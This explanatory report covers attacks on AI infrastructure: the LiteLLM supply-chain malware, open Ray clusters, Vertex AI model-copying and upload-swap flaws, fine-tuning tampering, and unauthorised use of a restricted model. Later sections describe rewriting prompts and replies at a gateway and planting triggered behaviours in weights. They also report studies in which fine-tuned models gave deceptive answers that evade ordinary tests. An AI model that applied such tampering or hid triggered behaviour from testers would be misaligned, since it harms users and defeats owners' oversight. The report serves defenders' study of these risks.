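LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it got the malicious one. This gave TeamPCP the credentials to publish LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who described this as the group's standard method. The group puts malware in one programming tool, steals credentials from the developers who install it, and uses them to publish malicious versions of those developers' own tools.

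LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the attacker bypassed the build system and uploaded the malicious releases directly to PyPI, probably through a maintainer's account. CloudSEK, a security company, writes instead that LiteLLM's build system produced and published them. LiteLLM's account has better support. FutureSearch (2026), whose researcher discovered the attack, found no matching release in LiteLLM's public code, and the official Python advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduced, also describes a stolen token followed by an upload.

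It is less clear whether TeamPCP wanted LiteLLM because it was AI software. CloudSEK, which sells monitoring for AI systems, says this was probably the largest supply-chain attack targeting AI infrastructure, but Trend Micro concludes that the campaign did not specifically target AI. A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, pointed out that TeamPCP's recent targets all run in places likely to contain valuable credentials. That would explain why the group chose two security scanners as well as a gateway.

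### What the malicious releases did

The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. They had hidden the malware in the gateway's main program, so it ran only when someone loaded that program. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. It added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could run once the package was installed, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

The malware first searched the machine for more than 50 kinds of secret, including cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for AI providers. If it found credentials for Amazon's cloud, it used them to request more secrets stored there. It then encrypted the secrets it had collected and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

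On machines in a Kubernetes cluster, the malware read secrets from across the cluster and tried to start a program with full privileges on every machine. If this worked, an infection on one machine could give the attackers control of all the others, including any running models.

The malware also installed a backdoor, a program that checked for new software from the attackers about every 50 minutes and ran any it found. The backdoor survived restarts, and uninstalling LiteLLM did not remove it.

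Callum McMahon, a research scientist at FutureSearch, discovered the attack by accident while testing a plugin that had installed LiteLLM as a component. A mistake in the malware made it start so many processes that his machine crashed. Trend Micro believes the theft could have continued for days or weeks without the crash. By 13:03 UTC, someone had used the project owner's account to close the public report, and hundreds of bots were flooding the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the owner's account.

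### How long the packages were available

LiteLLM says the malicious packages were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which matches SOCRadar's timeline. Trend Micro puts the quarantine about three hours after publication. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026), Google investigated the effect on its own toolkit for AI agents and found that people could have installed an affected version for more than six hours.

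Some of these figures measure different things. A quarantine stops new downloads from PyPI, but companies often keep their own copies of packages and could have installed those later. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the malicious versions by 16:00 UTC, and LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems. Trend Micro's figure of three hours also refers to the quarantine, so this distinction does not explain it. A company deciding whether to replace its keys would be safer using the longest period.

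### How much was stolen

CloudSEK published the best-known figures, about 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines, in an August 2026 report. Hudson Rock, another security company, obtained an archive of the stolen files and described it in InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*. Later that month, Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reported police estimates for TeamPCP's whole campaign.

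| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK | More than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines | Possible exposure through Trivy, LiteLLM and KICS, another security scanner |
| InfoStealers | 153 GB in 433,909 files | A compressed archive, with 118,829 records of build runs linked to 2,488 company domains |
| SOCRadar | About 340 GB | The stolen collection after decompression |
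| Australian police, in Help Net Security | More than 1,000 organisations, over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 GB | All of TeamPCP's attacks |
| eSecurity Planet | 195 TB | An estimate from a separate report |

The 434,000 figure is probably a count of files, not pipelines. It almost exactly matches the number of files in Hudson Rock's archive, and The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack* (2026) describes CloudSEK's data as coming from roughly 434,000 captured files. One pipeline can produce many files. The 195 TB estimate is hard to believe without further evidence because it is more than 500 times the size of the decompressed collection.

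Most of the organisations in these totals were not victims of the LiteLLM compromise. SOCRadar examined the dates in 2,188 organisations' records and found that 2,085 (95%) first appeared before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM releases came out. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. Hudson Rock attributes the stolen data to machines that ran LiteLLM, but this cannot be true of the records from before 24 March. SecurityWeek later added a note about SOCRadar's finding to its article *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*.

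That leaves 103 organisations that first appeared on or after 24 March. LiteLLM could have had more victims than this, since the records are incomplete and the malicious releases may have hit some of the earlier organisations a second time.

An organisation's appearance in the records also does not prove that anyone broke into its systems. CloudSEK calls its figures "reconstructed exposure" and says each case needs checking. Volkswagen, for example, appears with 2,242 build runs but no secrets in the sample. However, SOCRadar found OpenAI keys belonging to 157 organisations, and a thief could use any that still worked to run models at the owner's expense.

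### What happened to the stolen credentials

SOCRadar found a broker advertising the data on Telegram. It also reported that the security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. Earlier in the campaign, intruders used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account and take about 92 GB of compressed data, according to the EU's cybersecurity team.

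Mercor, a company that helps AI developers train their models, was another victim of TeamPCP's campaign. 24tv.ua's *Таємний агент Google викрив масштабну хакерську мережу, проникнувши у їхні ряди*, a Ukrainian summary of Ars Technica's reporting, lists it alongside OpenAI and GitHub but does not specify whether the attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM or what they took. The breach also mattered to other companies because outsiders reportedly used material from Mercor to help find Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model.

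Google used a false online identity to spend months gaining the trust of a hacker who was then invited to join TeamPCP, Google researcher Austin Larsen told Ars Technica. Through the hacker, Google got into a private chat with about 12 core members and found a server full of stolen credentials. It sent hundreds of warnings to cloud providers so that they could cancel the credentials before anyone used them for extortion.

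Google passed its evidence to authorities in the United States and Australia. On 26 August, Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in Western Australia. They face 14 charges between them. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police allege the men were "principal participants" who received payment in cryptocurrency. Police have not ruled out further arrests.

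### The maintainers' response

LiteLLM's maintainers replaced their credentials, paused new releases and hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, to investigate. They checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering, and an outside company, Veria Labs, reviewed that result. On 30 March they released version 1.83.0 through a new pipeline that keeps the steps of a release more separate.

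The maintainers also started signing their Docker images, ready-made packages for running the gateway, so that operators can check where an image came from. Signed images would not have stopped the March attack, which affected the PyPI packages and not the official images. For earlier PyPI releases, the maintainers published digital fingerprints that let users check that their copies are unaltered.

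The official OSV advisory, *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), told anyone who had installed and run the malicious releases to assume that the attackers had every credential LiteLLM could reach. Companies therefore had to replace all of those credentials, not just their AI keys. They also had to look for the backdoor, because an attacker who still had access to a machine could steal the new credentials, much as may have happened at Aqua.

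### What control of a gateway would allow

An intruder in the gateway can read conversations even if the connections to the application and the model provider are encrypted, because the gateway handles the text in readable form.

The intruder could also change text as it passes through the gateway, for example by adding a line to the system prompt in every request. The stored prompt would stay the same, so comparing it with a clean copy would not reveal the change, as it could for an edit in a database like Lilli's. The intruder could also alter the reply, so that the clerk reads that a policy does not cover a burst pipe when the insurance company's model answered that it does. If the reply includes a request for the application to use a tool, the intruder could change that too, within the limits of the application's permissions.

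The gateway's settings match each model's name to a provider's address. An intruder could redirect requests just by replacing that address with one for a cheaper model or a model they control, and the application would still request the original by name. The company might detect the switch through repeated sampling, or by noticing that its usual provider was billing it for fewer requests.

A thief with a stolen provider key can use the model, but normally can't read or alter other people's conversations. The gateway's own master key is more dangerous. CloudSEK lists the gateway's configuration among the things the malware stole. If that included a master key, and the thief could reach the gateway over the internet, they could log in as an administrator until the owner replaced the key.

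Nobody appears to have reported that TeamPCP read, altered or redirected model traffic. SOCRadar and CloudSEK describe credential theft and attempts to gain lasting access, but no interference with conversations. LiteLLM's hosted service and official Docker image were unaffected, so many working gateways were not compromised. Still, some production systems ran the malicious releases, and the backdoor could download any program the attackers chose, so analysing the original malware can't rule out that they later intercepted traffic on a particular gateway.

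### Vulnerabilities in LiteLLM itself

In June 2026, researchers reported security flaws that also affected LiteLLM but were unrelated to TeamPCP. SOCRadar identifies them as CVE-2026-48710 and CVE-2026-42271. The attack exploited weak handling of the host header, the part of a web request that names the requested site. It let an outsider skip the login and run commands on the gateway.

With that access, an attacker could attempt any interception described above. They would have to reach the gateway over a network, but they would not need to steal the maintainers' credentials or wait for a company to install a malicious release.

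The March attack and the June flaws require different precautions. Companies that had already pinned LiteLLM to a specific version were safe in March because their systems did not automatically install the new releases. But a company that stays on an old version also keeps any vulnerabilities in it, so it has to check for security fixes and install them promptly.

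## Ray: a cluster dashboard that accepted jobs from anyone

Ray, a free program for spreading AI work across many machines, had no login until November 2025, so anyone who could reach its dashboard over a network could run programs on the machines behind it. Criminals exploited this in at least two campaigns, mostly to mine cryptocurrency.

### What the dashboard is for

Training or serving a large model often takes more than one machine. Ray divides the work among the machines in a cluster, which may number in the thousands. Ray has been downloaded more than 237 million times, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, and its main developer is the company Anyscale.

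An engineer runs work on the cluster by sending it a job, a request containing a command to run. The dashboard lists the jobs, their logs and the state of each machine. Anyone with access to it can also submit jobs, stop running processes and change the state of the cluster, as Amazon Web Services warns customers in *Ray Dashboard access and remote job submission*.

A job can contain almost any program, because Ray's developers cannot know in advance what users will want to compute. Ray's documentation has long warned that anyone who can connect to the dashboard or job interface can run any code.

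### The dispute over the missing login

In November 2023, security researchers reported five flaws in Ray. One was the missing login, listed as CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalogue of known software flaws. A researcher named Garcia told Dark Reading (*Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*) that an attacker needed only a network connection to Ray and basic Python.

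Anyscale said in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had fixed the other four CVEs but that the missing login was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". It argued that Ray is meant to run code that people send it, so someone who can reach the dashboard gains nothing they were not already meant to have. Operators therefore had to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. The company also feared that a login would give users false confidence and lead them to neglect the security of the surrounding network. It conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login later as an extra layer of security.

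Ray is designed to run whatever it receives, but that doesn't justify accepting jobs from strangers. SSH, the standard program for controlling a machine remotely, is also designed to run commands, and it normally requires a key or password first. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* pointed out that the company had a login on the Ray clusters it hosted for customers.

The worry about false confidence is more justified. Ray's eventual login uses a single secret token shared across the whole cluster. According to Ray's documentation, the token never expires, and it crosses the network in readable form unless the operator encrypts the connection. Relying on it alone on the public internet would be risky, though less risky than having no login.

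The US government's National Vulnerability Database still lists the flaw, along with Anyscale's view that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray is only for strictly controlled networks. Because of the dispute, operators had no repaired version to install. They had to find out for themselves that their clusters were open, and then close them.

### Two campaigns against open clusters

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes both campaigns. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo, which sells protection against this kind of attack. The first campaign began in late 2023, and Oligo made it public in March 2024. Intruders mined cryptocurrency, stole passwords and keys, and copied data from AI systems in use. Anyscale at first called Ray's acceptance of jobs from anyone "an expected behavior and a product feature", according to VentureBeat's *Anyscale addresses critical vulnerability on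 Ray framework but thousands were still exposed*. Anyscale then released a tool to help operators find open clusters.

Oligo discovered the second campaign in early November 2025, though it may have started in September 2024. The attackers were a different group called IronErn440. To find victims, they sent a test job to addresses across the internet. The job made any machine that ran it contact a web address the group was watching, so each contact revealed a cluster that would run a stranger's commands. The group later used the clusters it had taken over to search for more.

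Once inside, the attackers spread through the cluster using Ray's own scheduler, which assigns work to machines. Ray can list every working machine in a cluster, and users can send a job to a particular one. The attackers' program fetched the list and sent a job carrying the malware to each machine, without needing another flaw or a password. When a job failed, the attackers read the error messages in the dashboard and corrected the job, much as CodeWall's agent had used the errors from Lilli's database.

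To avoid notice, the group limited its mining to about 60% of the processors and gave its programs the names of ordinary system services. In one case the dashboard showed graphics chips as idle while a hidden program was using 23.9 GB of their memory. The malware also shut down rival miners, because several criminal groups had entered the same clusters.

Infected machines fetched updates every 15 minutes from GitLab, a code-sharing site. GitLab removed the group's account on 5 November, but the attackers had moved to GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote much of the malware, because the code was full of explanatory comments and needless messages. This is plausible, but the comments alone can't prove it.

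The attackers mainly took computing power. One cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. They also copied a password that gave full control of a database behind a company's live application, and used some clusters to flood other servers with traffic.

It is less certain that the attackers stole any models. Lumelsky and Elbaz found model files on some of the machines, and 240 GB of compressed code, models and datasets on one server, but they say only that the attackers could have taken the models. A summary by Wiz, another security company, lists proprietary models and datasets as stolen, which goes further than Oligo's evidence.

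### How many servers were open

Lumelsky and Elbaz say that more than 230,000 Ray servers were open to the internet in November 2025, though elsewhere in the article they give the number as over 200,000. They took the data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. Oligo confirmed that only some of the servers were vulnerable or compromised, and did not say how many.

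The size of the increase is also doubtful. The article describes it as tenfold, which would put the earlier figure at 20,000 or more, but it also says that Oligo saw only "a few thousand" at first. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) gave a much lower number, 315 affected machines worldwide on 28 March 2024. The companies probably used different criteria for what to count. Oligo's total is better read as the number of servers that looked like Ray from outside than as the number an intruder could have entered.

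The broader count of 320,102 comes from *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), which searched the internet for public language-model services built with any of 15 deployment programs. The count includes services with and without a login, so it doesn't measure how many models a stranger could take over. The study did find widespread unauthorised access and leaks of models and system information. Its count isn't directly comparable with Oligo's, because a Ray cluster may process data or train a model without serving one.

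*InferD* describes a similar reliance on the network for security in Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machine. Ollama accepts connections only from that machine by default, but operators who follow its instructions for sharing it among several users open it to every network the machine is on. Internet scanners list newly opened AI services within hours, so adding protection a week later may be too late.

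### What the same access could do to a model

Many of the intruders' jobs ran on machines that held AI models or handled requests to them. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers could see everything the programs on those machines were doing, including users' requests. If the insurance company's assistant ran on an open Ray cluster, a stranger might gain all five kinds of control over it.

| Kind of control | What a job on the serving machine could do | What might limit it |
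|---|---|---|
| Using the model | Send it questions directly, without a gateway key | The machine's capacity, since heavy use would slow the clerks' replies |
| Changing its instructions | Alter the system prompt in each request as it arrives | A restart from clean program files |
| Intercepting its traffic | Copy questions and replies as the serving engine handles them | A firewall that blocks unexpected outgoing connections |
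| Replacing the model | Load other weights into the engine, or overwrite the stored files | Storage that the cluster can read but not change |
| Stopping it | End the model's processes or delete its files | Automatic restarts and backups, unless the intruder can disable them too |

The job would also need enough permissions on the machine. An operator might limit what a job can reach by running Ray jobs apart from the model, or by giving each program access only to its own files. But as at a gateway, encryption would not help against someone with full control of the machine, because the serving engine can use the weights and the clerk's question only once they are decrypted.

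An intruder could also alter the serving engine while it runs to rewrite certain replies after the model produces them. Comparing the stored files with clean copies would not reveal this, nor would it reveal changes made in a gateway. Operators would have to inspect the running program or regularly send it test questions.

No one has reported that either group altered a model's answers. Mining was an easier way to make money. The same mining program works on almost any machine, and the attacker doesn't have to know what the victim's company does or find a buyer. To profit from the insurance assistant's answers, an intruder would have to learn how clerks use it and have something to gain from changing them, such as a false claim that the assistant could help get approved. A thief who copied a model's weights would need a buyer or a use for that particular model.

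Mining on rented cloud machines usually costs more than it earns, but on stolen machines the victim pays the bill. At the rental price Oligo estimated, the largest cluster it described would cost over $8,000 a day to rent.

However, researchers are more likely to notice mining than quieter uses of the same access, because mining occupies processors for weeks and connects to known mining services, whereas someone could copy a model once and leave. The criminals in the two campaigns picked thousands of clusters because they were open, so the campaigns provide little evidence of what a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would do with one chosen cluster.

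### A flaw that got past the network boundary

Anyscale's argument in 2023 depended on operators keeping strangers off the network. A later flaw, CVE-2025-62593, let an attacker reach Ray on a developer's laptop through the developer's web browser, even if the laptop accepted no outside connections.

Ray's developers had tried to stop web pages from sending it jobs by rejecting any request whose User-Agent, the label with which a browser identifies itself, began with "Mozilla". But Firefox and Safari allow a web page to change that label. Browsers also normally prevent a page on one site from communicating freely with another, so the attack also used DNS rebinding. The malicious page's address first points to the attacker's server, and the attacker then points it to the visiting developer's own machine. The browser still treats both as the same site and lets the page send Ray a job.

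The attack only required a developer to open a malicious page or see a malicious advertisement. NVD's *CVE-2025-62593 Detail* lists GitHub's severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates the flaw one step below critical because the victim has to visit the page.

Ray 2.52.0 fixed CVE-2025-62593 on 26 November 2025, but attackers were exploiting older versions the following summer. On 17 August 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. It gave federal agencies until 20 August to patch Ray or stop running it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026) confirmed on Anyscale's behalf that the listing was accurate, but did not describe the attacks or name any victims.

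GitHub's advisory announcing the flaw, *GHSA-Q279-JHRF-CC6V* (2025), blamed the developers' "longstanding decision" not to require a login. Saglam accepts that a login would have stopped this kind of attack, because the malicious page could not have read or guessed the token. In 2023, Anyscale thought a login might be useful "in certain contexts". It now makes a stronger case for one, telling operators that isolation and authentication are "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other".

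### From an optional login to a default one

Anyscale's first remedy, the tool it released in 2024, checked whether outsiders could connect to a cluster. It could miss an opening if the operator's network redirected traffic in an unusual way. It could also raise a false alarm, because it did not check whether the program accepting the connection was Ray or whether that program required a login.

Ray added a login in version 2.52.0. Saglam (2025) said in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that it would be on by default, but Anyscale released it switched off. VulnCheck, a company that can assign numbers in the CVE catalogue of software flaws, promptly registered the unsafe default as a separate flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) shows that VulnCheck withdrew the entry within a week, after the catalogue's managers decided that it was not a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's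 product security model". They later added that it conflicted with the existing entry for the missing login.

Under that ruling, whether an unsafe default counts as a flaw depends on how the developer says people should use the product. This is partly reasonable, since almost any powerful tool is dangerous if its owner ignores the instructions. But it makes the catalogue less useful to an operator who never read Ray's instructions and relies on a scanner to find known flaws.

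The login was still optional in August 2026. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns it on by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 does so for every cluster. Operators can still switch it off, but Ray then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it. The new default doesn't protect clusters that stay on older versions.

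## Vertex AI: an uploaded model that could copy the models beside it

Ray's developers expected operators to keep strangers off the cluster. A commercial hosting platform can't do that, because it exists to run what its customers upload, and an uploaded model can contain code as well as weights. In 2024, security researchers showed that a malicious model on Vertex AI, Google's hosting platform, could copy the other models the same customer had deployed there.

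### How the platform runs a customer's model

Suppose the insurance company trains a model to flag suspicious claims and wants Google to run it. Google Cloud's *Import models to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, which uses Vertex AI's current name, describes the steps. The company puts the model file in cloud storage and adds it to the platform's model registry. It also chooses a container, a package that holds the program that will load the model and everything that program needs. Google supplies ready-made containers for common kinds of model, but customers can build their own. When an engineer deploys the model, the platform starts the container and gives it an address where applications can send requests.

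The container runs in a "tenant project", an area of Google's cloud that Google manages and reserves for one customer's project. Programs there act through service accounts, which are identities for software. The damage a malicious model can do depends largely on what its service account is allowed to access.

A custom container is a program, and a model file can be one too, as Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* explains. Developers often save Python models with a tool called pickle, which lets a file include instructions for rebuilding its contents. Those instructions can be any Python code, and they run when a program loads the file, before it can check that the file holds a model. An altered file can therefore take over its container even if nobody uses the model. Some newer formats avoid this problem by storing only numbers, but they don't help if the container itself is malicious.

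### Two findings from 2024

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its first findings on Vertex AI in November 2024 (The Hacker News, 2024).

One flaw involved custom jobs, programs that customers run on the platform to train or adjust a model. According to Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, a user needed only permission to create a job, but the job ran under a service account with much broader access. The job could read every table in the project's data warehouse and read, overwrite or delete anything in the project's storage. A junior data scientist allowed to start training jobs might have used one to read customer records that their own account could not access.

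For the other finding, the researchers poisoned an ordinary model by changing its container to give them a remote command line, then deployed it in their own test environment. Its service account had broad read-only access, which let them copy the containers and stored files of every other model deployed from the same project.

They also copied the adapters of fine-tuned language models. An adapter is a set of extra weights, produced by fine-tuning, that changes how the original model behaves. Google's console had disabled the export button for these models, but the files were still readable in storage. A thief would need the original model to run a stolen adapter, but Unit 42 warns that adapters can expose sensitive information from the training data.

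In the scenario Unit 42 proposed, an attacker publishes the poisoned model on a public site and an employee deploys it without knowing it is poisoned, so the attacker never has to log in to the console. The test showed that an uploaded model could copy other models belonging to the same customer, but it did not show that anyone could reach another customer's models. Read-only access would not have let the attacker replace or stop the neighbouring models.

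Google fixed both problems, according to Unit 42, which did not describe the changes or report any real victims.

### Later findings on Google and other platforms

Researchers kept finding Google services that ran customers' code with too much access. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) examined a version of Ray that Google hosts on Vertex AI. Unit 42's *Double Agents* covered the platform's service for running AI agents. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) summarised research by the security company Varonis on Google's chatbot builder.

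| Finding | What an intruder needed | What they could have gained | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026 | A view-only role in a project with a hosted Ray cluster | Full control of the cluster's main machine, and a service account that could read and change stored data | Called the service "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team |
| Unit 42, March 2026 | A malicious agent running in the customer's project | Read access to all the project's stored files and to some of Google's private software | Revised its documentation and advised customers to give agents a restricted account of their own |
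| Varonis, in SC Media, July 2026 | Basic permissions on one chatbot | Chat logs, credentials and possibly control of every chatbot in the project | Patched the flaw between April and June 2026 |

Google treated the first two largely as customer configuration issues. But a warning in the documentation is a weak remedy, because a customer who gives a colleague a role called "Viewer" has little reason to expect it to include full control of a machine. Google told Unit 42 that separate controls stop the agents' service account from altering the software Google supplies to all customers. The ability to alter that software would have been a far more serious failure.

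*Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 972,546 public AI applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, describes a similar earlier flaw at Replicate. The company had mistakenly put several customers' applications on a shared network, which a malicious application could have used to steal private models or manipulate their answers. In their own tests, Gu and colleagues found no such failure of isolation between applications on any of the three platforms.

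They did find 27 applications with backdoors in their code. Some had been online for more than a year and had spread because the platforms let developers copy one another's applications. Hugging Face accepts any container, while ModelScope requires developers to start from one it has approved. That restriction makes it harder to hide malicious code in the base container, but developers still add their own programs on top.

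Praetorian's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a deployed model that gave access to more systems than any on Vertex AI. Praetorian, which sells security testing, says its staff opened a free trial account on a hosting platform and deployed a model that accepted a web address as part of a question. The model fetched code from that address and ran it. From the model's container, the testers could reach the provider's internal services and databases, which should have been closed to customers.

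This is a vendor's account of its own work. It doesn't name the platform, give a date, or include technical evidence that outsiders could check. It lists what an attacker could have taken but doesn't say what the testers opened. The method is believable because it relies on the same feature as the poisoned model on Vertex AI, but the account can't show how common the problem is.

### Replacing a model through the registry

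An intruder with the right permissions can also replace a model, using the registry's ordinary features. On Google's platform, a user can import a model as a new version of an existing one. One version always has the alias "default", and Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* explains that the platform uses that version whenever a user does not specify another in a command. The intruder could upload an altered version of the claims model, move the alias to it and wait for an engineer to deploy the claims model as usual. Deleting the current default can have a similar effect, because the platform then gives the alias to the next most recent version.

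The alias resembles the label on a stored prompt, but moving it probably takes effect more slowly, because a model already in service would normally keep running until someone redeploys it. That gives the owner some time to notice the change.

*Pickle in the Middle*, from June 2026, describes how an outsider could have replaced a model before it reached the registry. Google's Python toolkit for Vertex AI first copied each upload to a temporary storage bucket. If the customer did not choose a bucket, the toolkit built the bucket's name from the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across Google's cloud, so an attacker who knew the project ID could create that bucket first, in their own account. The toolkit checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, and sent the model there.

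The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds before Google's service read the file. In the test, Unit 42's program detected the upload after 0.8 seconds and had swapped the file by 1.4 seconds. When the simulated customer deployed the model, the researchers' code ran and sent them the service account's credentials. The attack worked only if the default bucket for that region did not yet exist.

Google added random characters to the bucket names on 31 March 2026 and an ownership check on 15 April. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Unit 42 had seen no exploitation of the flaw. Customers have to install the corrected toolkit themselves, so those still using a vulnerable version remain exposed.

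The stolen credentials also let the researchers read the weights of another deployed model, much as the poisoned model had in 2024. The service account had the same name in both cases. Google's earlier fix may have closed only the route that Unit 42 reported. The two 2026 fixes likewise stop the swap, but Unit 42 mentions no change to what the service account can read.

### Retraining a model with a few thousand examples

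An intruder with access to a fine-tuning console can make a replacement from the owner's model. They supply examples of the behaviour they want, and the platform adjusts the model's weights to fit. On Vertex AI, the result appears in the registry as a new model, which someone still has to deploy. The intruder could avoid deploying it themselves by secretly adding examples to the data for a routine retraining and letting the owner deploy the result.

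Fine-tuning often changes surprisingly few numbers. In a common method called LoRA, the original weights stay fixed and training produces only an adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and d columns, the adjusted table is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and α sets the strength of the change. With d = 4,096 and r = 32, W contains about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter 262,144, or 1.6% as many.

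In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. When they tested the model on questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", it gave harmful or deceptive answers. This result is known as emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions for each. All these sets caused more misalignment than the insecure code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, so an owner who checks for tampering by reading through the training data could miss effective tampering.

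A later replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), trained GPT-4o on insecure code and found more misalignment on all six of its tests. Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on a test of truthfulness and 13.4 on the researchers' general test of alignment.

However, the effect depends on the original model as well as on the new examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also tested models from four other families, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. Those that had behaved best beforehand tended to deteriorate most (r = −0.60). It also cites an earlier study in which insecure code caused no emergent misalignment in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would later answer badly.

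Emergent misalignment would mostly be a nuisance to an intruder, because a claims assistant that gives sinister answers to small talk would soon attract attention. Someone who wanted it to reject valid claims would train it on rejected claims, perhaps mixed with many correct decisions. The experiments don't test that kind of attack, but they show that a few thousand examples can be enough to change a large commercial model's behaviour, and that the person who chose the examples may not foresee all the changes.

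### Why changed weights are hard to inspect and undo

Anyone who compared the old and new prompts of the bank's valuation assistant would spot the changed digit, but comparing two sets of weights shows only that millions of numbers differ. If the owner recorded a digital fingerprint or signature of the approved file, a mismatch would reveal a swap, but not what the new weights do. This check would not catch tampering during an approved retraining, because the owner would expect the weights to change and would sign the result.

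IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme to find hidden behaviours in trained models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Searching the weights for statistical oddities is quick but becomes much less effective on large models. Working backwards to find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour was more successful but needs far more computing power. Reese and colleagues conclude that today's large language models have too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods to work.

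Test questions can also fail to reveal a change to a model. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o models fine-tuned partly on insecure code gave misaligned answers more often when the question came with programming-related text, such as a web application template. Common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave this kind of trigger in place, so a model may pass an ordinary test and still misbehave in the setting where people use it.

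Restoring the system prompt does not undo any of this, because the altered weights determine how the model responds to the prompt. If an intruder had trained the insurance assistant to reject claims for water damage, the original instructions to treat every claim fairly might reduce the bias or hide it in some conversations, but the bias would remain in the weights.

The owner has to restore the earlier weights. This is easy if the fine-tuning produced a separate adapter, which engineers can remove, or if they kept a clean copy of the whole model. They also need to know when the tampering happened, because any later version trained from the altered model may have inherited the change. Without a clean copy, they would have to repair the altered weights, and Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a hidden behaviour completely and be sure it is gone.

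## Claude Mythos Preview: outsiders who came in through a contractor

In April 2026, a small group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had kept from the public because of its skill at attacking software. The group could use the model, but nobody has reported that they copied it, changed its answers or read anyone else's conversations. The access was still serious because Anthropic's main protection against misuse was to limit who could use the model.

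### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic (2026) announced the model on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations received access, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

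Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's developers do not yet know about. The Next Web reported that the model could also write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. In one test it combined four browser flaws to escape the barriers between a web page and the rest of the computer. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

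Defenders can use the same ability to repair software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used a preview of the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start on this work.

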